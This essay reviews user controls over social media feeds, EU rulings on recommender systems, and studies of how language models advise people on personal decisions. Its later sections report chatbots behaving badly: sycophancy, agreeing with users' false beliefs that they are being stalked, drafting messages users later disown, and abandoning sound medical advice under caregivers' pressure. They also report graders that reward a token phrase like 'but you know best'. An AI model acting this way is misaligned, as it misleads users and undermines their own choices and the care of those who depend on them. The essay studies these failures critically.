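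YouTube introduced a custom feed for US users in May 2026, as reported in Android Authority's *YouTube now lets you create a 'custom feed' about anything you want* (2026). Users write a request, such as one for short guided meditations after work, and get a separate feed beside the normal one. YouTube allows one custom feed at a time and deletes the request after 30 days without use. Videos watched in the custom feed are added to the user's history and may change the normal feed too. According to PPC Land's *YouTube lets viewers build their own feed with a text prompt*, the feature works only with watch and search history switched on. People who keep these off for privacy must therefore give up some control over their data to shape their feed this way.

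In April 2026, X gave paying users feeds on more than 75 topics, according to MacRumors' *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users* (2026). It also let people hide topics from the main feed for 24 hours at a time. X has built prototypes that offer more control, including one in which the user writes a request and gets sliders for the share of each topic. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, has not released them because he doubts that people can express what they want through such controls, or that X could turn their settings into a good feed, according to Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026). He is also unsure whether X should override someone's choice to see no news when there is an earthquake or a terrorist attack. X could settle that question by asking people whether they want an exception for emergencies.

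Other changes at X have reduced the effect of users' choices. Social Media Today reports that X began ranking posts in the Following feed with its AI model, Grok, unless users switched back to chronological order. The app also opens on the For You feed even if the user was on Following when they closed it.

Bluesky lets anyone build a feed and share it. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports tens of thousands of these feeds, some with tens of thousands of users. This gives people a choice of goals, because a feed's maker can decide what it favours, and most users can adopt a feed without learning to build one.

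There don't seem to be any independent audits of the new Instagram and YouTube tools, or published figures on how many people use them. RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New 'Your Algorithm' Controls for U.S. Reels Users* reports that Meta sees its tool mainly as a reassurance, which people want to have even if they seldom use it. *PILOT* (2025), a small test of other designs, suggests that written requests may supplement buttons more than replace them. When ten people had several kinds of control at once, nine used the buttons on individual posts and four wrote a request. Six participants wanted more variety or balance, but the controls didn't let them ask for it directly.

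### Feeds ranked by what people say they want

Controls over the goal matter most if people's clicks are a poor guide to what they value. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) tested this on Twitter (now X). The researchers asked each user about roughly twenty tweets and scored each one 1 if the user wanted it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want it. They compared the ten highest-scoring tweets with the ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had put first. The tweets people said they wanted contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, were less partisan, and were less likely to express hostility towards the other side.

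This simulation reordered a few tweets, so it doesn't show how people would use such a feed over months. They might read it less, or their answers might partly reflect what they thought they ought to want. But the comparison shows that the choice of goal affects what people see, even when the system chooses from the same small set of posts.

Asking about every post would be impractical, so other researchers have asked people about their values. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted reliable news but often engaged with unreliable sources. Each built a news feed for an imaginary person. Participants rated these feeds as more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement, and their feeds also had more reliable sources, though they kept some entertaining and personally relevant posts. However, the researchers had excluded people whose behaviour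 matched their stated preferences, and participants may have liked the feeds partly because they had made them.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* instead built feeds from an interview with each user. In its experiment, 48% of people preferred the feed based on their interview and 29% preferred the baseline. Making interview-based feeds the default for everyone would have gone against the preference of that 29%.

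### What European law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and, if they offer several ways of ranking, to let users switch between them directly and easily. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling (analysing personal data to predict things such as a person's interests). Neither article requires platforms to make the option without profiling the default, or to let users choose the goal of a personalised feed.

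Platforms have complied unevenly. Sitra's *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms*, a guide from a Finnish public fund, gave Pinterest one out of five for usability because it seemed to have no off switch. Snapchat had one, but users had to go through their profile, settings and a page of advanced services to find it.

The most detailed ruling so far concerns Meta. In April 2025, Bits of Freedom, Convocation Research + Design, EDRi and GFF (2025) filed a complaint that Facebook and Instagram made the non-profiled feed hard to find and wouldn't let people set it as their default. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, then took Meta to court. Fabbri (2026) explains in *Ineffective by design* that people could select the non-profiled feed, but the apps returned to the profiled one when users reopened them or moved to another section.

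In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to keep each user's choice and make the option easy to find. It held that making people choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. Meta changed its apps for most Dutch users in January 2026. In March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. The order applies only in the Netherlands.

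Bits of Freedom had also complained that people who chose the non-profiled feed lost important functions. Neither court ruled on this because the group hadn't attached a formal claim to it. The question still matters because a platform could offer a lasting, easily found alternative but discourage people from using it by making it worse.

The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, had issued no official interpretation of the rule on switching by July 2026, according to Fabbri. It did examine the non-profiled option in a case against the shopping site AliExpress. AliExpress promised to let users opt out of personalisation, and the Commission made its commitments binding. Tech Policy Press' *Lessons from AliExpress' Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act* calls this a good start but criticises its lack of detail. AliExpress' €550 million fine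 in July 2026 was for a separate failure to assess and reduce the risks from illegal products, including risks its recommender contributed to, according to Law Society of Ireland's *AliExpress handed €550 million DSA fine* (2026).

The Commission's latest cases challenge platforms' design more directly. In July 2026 it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram are addictive by design, and called on Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*). In November it accused TikTok of drawing people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. Officials called this their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). TikTok can still contest the findings, and could be fined up to 6% of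 its global annual revenue. Changing the feed's goal would affect every user, not only those who look for an alternative under Articles 27 and 38.

### Who sets the default

If few people change their settings, whoever chooses the default largely decides what most people see. *Measuring Risk* (2026), from KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, reports that Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional reminder to take a break. Social Media Today argues that people say they want control over their feeds but really want convenience. The Commission doesn't yet know how often people switch to a feed that isn't based on profiling or use other controls, and in August 2025 it invited bids for research into this.

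People may rarely use an alternative to the default because they are happy with the default, don't know about the alternative, can't find it, or have learned that pressing buttons changes little. In the Dutch case, people who did choose could find their choice undone the next time they opened the app. Usage figures from such a design are weak evidence of how many people would keep a choice that lasted.

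A control can be worthwhile even if only a few people use it. TikTok has more than a billion monthly users, so a setting that 1% of them used would serve over ten million people. They may include those who most need it, such as people recovering from a gambling addiction. But the setting doesn't help people who would want a different feed but never look for one.

Companies also have reason to prefer controls with little effect. KGI reports that TikTok's leadership initially required that new screen-time tools reduce use of the app by no more than 5%. YouTube says it is monitoring how its custom feed affects views, watch time and revenue. Letting users choose the goal is likely to cost a platform more than letting them improve its guesses, because some will choose a goal that keeps them on the app for less time.

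The Brussels Times' *Fix our feed* describes a campaign to have platforms turn off behavioural profiling by default and let users turn it on if they want it. This would protect people who never open the settings, but it would also set the same default for people with different goals. A new user who follows nobody would see nothing in a feed of followed accounts, and someone with an unusual hobby might find little of interest in a list of popular videos.

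Users could instead choose their own default. A platform could ask them at sign-up, with no answer selected in advance, and keep their answer until they change it. People who don't want to judge ranking algorithms could pick an organisation they trust to do it. An addiction charity could maintain a feed without betting content, and a library one that favours reliable news. Bluesky's shared feeds show that people will adopt rankings made by others. These organisations would gain considerable influence, as would those that vet medical decision aids, so they should publish what their feeds favour and make it easy for users to leave.

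Asking new users which feed they want doesn't remove the problem of defaults. Some people will skip the question or pick the first answer, and the platform still has to show them something. Researchers could measure how much this matters by randomising the order of the answers for new users, then asking them a month later which feed they would choose. If the order strongly affected what people chose at sign-up but had little effect on their later answers, many would have ended up with a default they didn't want.

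## What language models do when people ask them for advice

Feeds come with settings, but a chatbot gives its recommendation in a few paragraphs of text, and users can't easily see which judgements went into it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations from spring 2026 and found that people asked for advice on what they should do in 6% of them. Of these conversations, 27% concerned health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% money. For many such decisions, the best option depends on what the person values.

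### Three ways to serve people who disagree

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model could respond when people reasonably disagree. Under Overton pluralism, it sets out the range of reasonable answers. (The Overton window is the range of views that a society treats as acceptable.) Under steerable pluralism, it answers from an outlook that the user has stated. Under distributional pluralism, its answers to many users match the spread of views in a population.

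Suppose a patient asks whether to have her knee replaced. An Overton answer would cover surgery now, surgery later and no surgery, with people's reasons for each. If she said she feared dependence more than complications, a steerable model would explain why that favours surgery. A distributional model would recommend surgery in 60% of conversations if 60% of such patients preferred it.

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey but poor for giving advice. Suppose 60% of patients want surgery and 40% don't. A model that recommends surgery 60% of the time, regardless of who is asking, matches what the patient wants only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Recommending surgery to everyone would match 60% of patients, and an adviser that found out what each patient wanted could in principle match them all.

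Researchers measure Overton pluralism by asking people whether an answer represents their view. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan et al., 2025) did this with 1,209 Americans and eight models. A model's score is the share of distinct viewpoints that its answers represented adequately, according to the people who held them. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1, so a typical answer left out most viewpoints. A perfect score isn't always desirable, since some viewpoints rest on factual mistakes, but scores this low suggest that many users get answers that don't adequately represent their views.

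Researchers measure distributional pluralism by comparing a model's answers with survey results. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) gives 100 for a perfect match and 0 for doing no better than assuming every answer is equally common. The best model scored about 41. Training models to follow instructions raised their scores on questions where people mostly agree but lowered them on questions where people differ, which matter most for preference-sensitive decisions.

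Tests of steerable pluralism give a model a description of a person or outlook and check whether its answers change to fit. The models in *SimBench* had particular trouble answering as members of specific demographic groups. Even a model that did this well could mislead individuals. Dorothy and Bridget, the knee patients aged 85 and 86, belong to the same group but wanted opposite things. Adapting advice to what a user says she wants is much safer than adapting it to her age. All these scores come from 2025 models, which newer ones have since replaced.

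### What developers' rules say about autonomy

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already listed empowering developers and users among its goals. The 2026 update adds defaults for supporting agency, but makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation.

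Faithfulness and agency can conflict. Someone who writes "just tell me whether to have the operation" has made her intent clear, and a long explanation of the trade-offs would ignore it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on a related problem, in which a user is about to send an angry email. The model can point out that she may regret it and help her reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as her decision. Ruth Chang likewise distinguishes predicting a person's commitment from making it for them.

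Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar in philosophy to the old one. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Advice often involves difficult cases, because the model has to judge how much reflection a person would welcome.

Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models is *Claude's Constitution*. Anthropic describes it as emphasising that good guidance should be honest and preserve the user's autonomy. But the constitution also says that Claude's behaviour may not always live up to these ideals. Researchers have to look at real conversations to find out how often it does.

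### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They count people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Anthropic gives the example of a man deciding whether to quit his job. Claude might wrongly convince him that he is unsuited to other work, lead him to put pay above the creative work he cares about, or draft a cover letter that hides his real motives, which he then sends unchanged.

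Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations from none to severe, after a smaller model had removed irrelevant ones such as coding help. No researcher read individual users' conversations. The approximate rates were:

| What could be distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
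| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe cases are alarming but unlike ordinary advice. In some, Claude agreed with users who believed that conspirators were stalking them. In others, it wrote every message in a courtship, including the emojis, and told the user how many hours to wait before replying.

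For decision support, the moderate column matters more. A conversation counts as moderate for actions if the user regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions, typically by asking "what should I do". Sharma and colleagues assume that a large chatbot has a hundred million conversations a day, so 1 in 113 would be nearly 900,000 a day. The averages also include many conversations about programming. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those about health, had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion.

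However, handing over a decision doesn't always leave a person worse off. Mary, who planned to follow her surgeon's advice under conditions she had spelled out, made an informed choice to delegate. If she had made the same arrangement with Claude, the classifier might well have counted it as potential disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is often harmless, which is one reason they call the disempowerment "potential".

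Severe cases are also so rare that small classifier errors can greatly change their estimated rates. The 1 in 1,300 figure corresponds to about 1,150 conversations in the sample. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would add 750 false cases. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

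The main results don't include how often Claude returned a decision to the user, which would most directly measure whether it leaves choices with people. The summaries of problem conversations suggest that it seldom did so in those cases. When users asked "am I wrong?" or "what should I say?", Claude gave verdicts and scripts without helping them work out what they valued. Anthropic describes Claude as "obliging rather than redirecting". But these summaries cover only conversations the classifier had flagged, so they can't show what Claude usually does.

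### Users like being told

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that a user had acted against her values or adopted a judgement that wasn't hers. They stayed above average when users had apparently come to believe something false, which is harder for them to notice than a message that didn't sound like them.

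This matters because developers train models partly on what people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which is software used in training to predict which answers people will like. For each of 360 invented requests designed to get Claude to take over, they generated 32 answers and selected those the preference model rated highest. This neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering answers substantially. So this form of training doesn't correct the problem, though it may not cause it.

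In the rated conversations, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That could reflect changes in the models, in who uses Claude, or in which users leave ratings, and the data can't separate these explanations.

Sycophancy probably contributes to the high ratings. In the spring 2026 conversations, Anthropic found it in 9% of requests for advice, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems. When researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 and its predecessor continue real conversations that had previously gone wrong, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often, though other changes to the model may have contributed to the improvement.

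A less sycophantic model does not necessarily leave people freer to choose. A chatbot could tell every unhappy employee to stay in a secure job and hold its position when they objected. It would score perfectly on a measure of sycophancy while still imposing its own view of how much security is worth.

### What people did next

Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted on a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and against their own values in 0.018%. In a typical case of the latter, someone sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote something like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, because transcripts end when the conversation does. A person who regrets a text message may tell the chatbot within the hour, but one who regrets turning down a job may not realise it until two years later, and then have no reason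 to mention it. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed distortion of value judgements, perhaps because people rarely notice that their values have shifted.

Transcripts also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. In the spring 2026 study, 22% of people mentioned having sought help elsewhere, including from family, friends and professionals. Some said they had turned to Claude because they couldn't afford a professional. Without the chatbot, they might have had no advice, and even a flawed answer could have widened their choices.

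*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that followed participants over time. They often took a chatbot's advice but got no clear long-term benefit to their well-being. Well-being is an indirect measure of informed choice, because a person can choose in line with her goals and still be unlucky. A better study would compare people's actions with the goals they had stated beforehand, as the Kenyan trial of career advice will, and ask them weeks later whether they still stood by their choice.

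### How alike the advice is

Asking a second chatbot is less helpful to a person who distrusts the first if both give the same answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on real requests that have many good answers, drawn from a collection of 26,000. Each model tended to repeat itself, and different companies' models also produced very similar answers. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared models with people on standard creativity tests and found that the models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

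Neither study was about personal decisions, so models might differ more on whether to change jobs than on metaphors. But if their advice is just as similar, a user who gets the same recommendation from three chatbots may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation. The same risk arises when one agent that consistently leans one way advises many teams of analysts.

*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) presents a theory of how AI can make people's results more alike even when it tries to serve each of them. Explaining exactly what they want takes effort, so people stop early and the AI fills in the rest with what is typical. Suppose two people want holidays that score 2 and 8 on a scale from restful to adventurous, and the average person wants a 5. If the AI gives equal weight to what each person tells it and to the average, it offers them 3.5 and 6.5, which halves the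 difference between them. In the theory, people with unusual tastes explain more, and those with the most unusual tastes do the task themselves.

In June 2026, CBS News reported on research by Sandra Matz of Columbia Business School, who said that language models make people's decisions more alike because they predict what is most likely (*AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*). The results in the paper, *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025), are more mixed. It tested agents that choose for people and found that personalising an agent changes what people lose.

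In the first of two studies, GPT-4o chose between pairs of Facebook pages for 1,000 users. Each user already followed both pages, so neither was a bad choice. Without information about the user, GPT-4o favoured the more popular page. It favoured popular pages much less when it had a description of the user, but its choices then covered a narrower range of topics.

In the second study, 348 people each picked at least ten films, books or podcasts from a list of 150, and agents picked for them from the same lists. These are the differences from people's own choices, in standard deviations:

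| Agent | How unusual the choices were | Variety of topics | Variety of personality types the choices appeal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | −1.42 | +0.25 | +0.26 |
| Personalised | +0.48 | +0.02 (no clear difference) | −0.17 |

The generic agent made much more conventional choices than people made for themselves. The personalised agent made less conventional choices than they did, but stayed closer to one type of taste. With most personalised agents, people who had picked unusual films were generally no more likely than others to get unusual picks. The exception was when the agent could see what they had chosen before in the same category.

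One part of the second study was closer to decision support because people made the final choice. They saw the items in random order, sorted by a generic version of ChatGPT, or sorted by a personalised one. The order made almost no difference to how unusual or varied their choices were. This suggests that letting people decide prevents much of the narrowing, but everyone could still browse all 150 items. Matz and colleagues did not test a chatbot that names only three films, which would give people far fewer options.

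One proposal is to let users set how far an agent should explore, or choose whether it should favour unusual picks or varied ones. This would suit people's different goals better than making all agents more adventurous, since someone who wants to see the popular film her friends are discussing loses nothing by making a conventional choice.

### When the user asks for something worse

A system that serves people's goals still has to tell them when a plan won't achieve those goals. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this when someone seeks advice on behalf of another person or an animal. They wrote 450 cases based on clinical guidelines, in which an adult child asked about an older parent, a parent about a child, or an owner about an animal. Each case had a recommended action and a clinically inferior one.

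The medical facts stayed the same while the caregiver's messages changed. Some caregivers asked a neutral question, some asked for the inferior action, some raised a concern, such as a practical constraint or a belief about what responsible care means, and some did both of the last two. Another model played the caregiver for up to five rounds, and a separate model judged the advice.

Most models at first gave appropriate advice in 88% to 96% of neutral cases, though one small model did so in only 74%. Mishra and colleagues then counted how often models later gave inappropriate advice in the cases they had initially got right. Caregivers' requests for the inferior action raised this rate by 10 to 51 percentage points, compared with conversations of the same length in which the caregiver stated no preference. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7% of these cases in its first reply,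 42% after one follow-up and 70% by the fifth round.

Stated alone, each of the five kinds of concern raised the rate by an average of only 2 to 7 percentage points. The rate rose much more when the caregiver combined a concern with a request for the worse action, and practical constraints had the largest effect. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 34% when the caregiver only asked for the worse action and 65% when the caregiver also gave a practical constraint as a reason.

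An adviser should respect a practical constraint, but there is usually more than one way to meet it. Suppose a daughter says she can't drive her father to physiotherapy three times a week and wants him to rest in bed instead. The adviser should accept that she can't drive him. But exercises at home would also avoid the drive, and they would keep him stronger. If they are no harder than bed rest for either the father or the daughter, bed rest is a dominated option, and the adviser can reject it without questioning anyone's goals. The results are consistent with the models treating the constraint as a reason to support whatever the caregiver had proposed, when they should have looked for better ways to meet it.

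But if the father is dying, exercise exhausts him, and he would rather spend his remaining energy on his grandchildren, rest may be the best choice, even though it will weaken him. The daughter might make the same request in both cases, so an adviser needs to know what the father wants before it can tell whether rest is a good way to achieve it.

In 112 eldercare cases, Mishra and colleagues had either the patient or the patient's adult child ask for the inferior action. Overall, models gave way to patients and to children about equally often. This is worrying because patients have much more right to accept a risk to themselves than their children have to accept it for them. The benchmark is also limited because it counts permitting the inferior action as agreeing to it. If a competent patient understands the risk and still wants the less effective treatment, a good doctor may object and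 then help her go ahead as safely as possible.

The judge was a language model, and two medical trainees checked only 60 conversations. They also found that models switched to inappropriate care more often when the caregiver asked for it. Researchers could test the difference between goals and means more directly by pairing the same request with two goals, one that it serves and one that it defeats. A good adviser would agree in the first case and object in the second, however often the user repeated the request.

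### Benchmarks of support for human agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scores chatbots on six behaviours that support people's control over their own decisions: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, deferring important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. The models it tested gave low to moderate support overall. More capable models were not consistently better, so developers can't count on general gains in capability to fix the problem.

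Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, so an average can hide the weakness that matters most to someone with unusual goals. The benchmark's separate scores for correcting misinformation and for leaving values alone are more useful, because together they roughly match the distinction between means and goals in the caregiving cases. A model should score well on both, so that it corrects a false belief that would lead a patient to refuse surgery but doesn't lecture Bridget about her dislike of risk.

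Deferring important decisions to the user is harder to score. Toby, who told his consultant "I'm in your hands", would get worse service from a chatbot that always handed the decision back to him. A fairer test would include some users who have explained what they value and asked for a recommendation, and would credit the model for making one.

A model can also score higher through wording alone. Sharma and colleagues reviewed their own automatic grader and found that it sometimes rated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". Training a model on such scores might teach it to add the phrase without changing its advice. Benchmarks could guard against this by checking whether the answer contains what a person would need to choose differently, such as a real alternative and when it would be better.

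*HumanAgencyBench* scores answers to simulated requests, but people seeking advice often argue with the answer. Claude Sonnet 5 would have looked fairly reliable in the caregiving test if the researchers had stopped after its first reply. Agency benchmarks also need to continue past the first reply, with some users who push back because the model misunderstood their goal and others because they want it to approve a bad plan.
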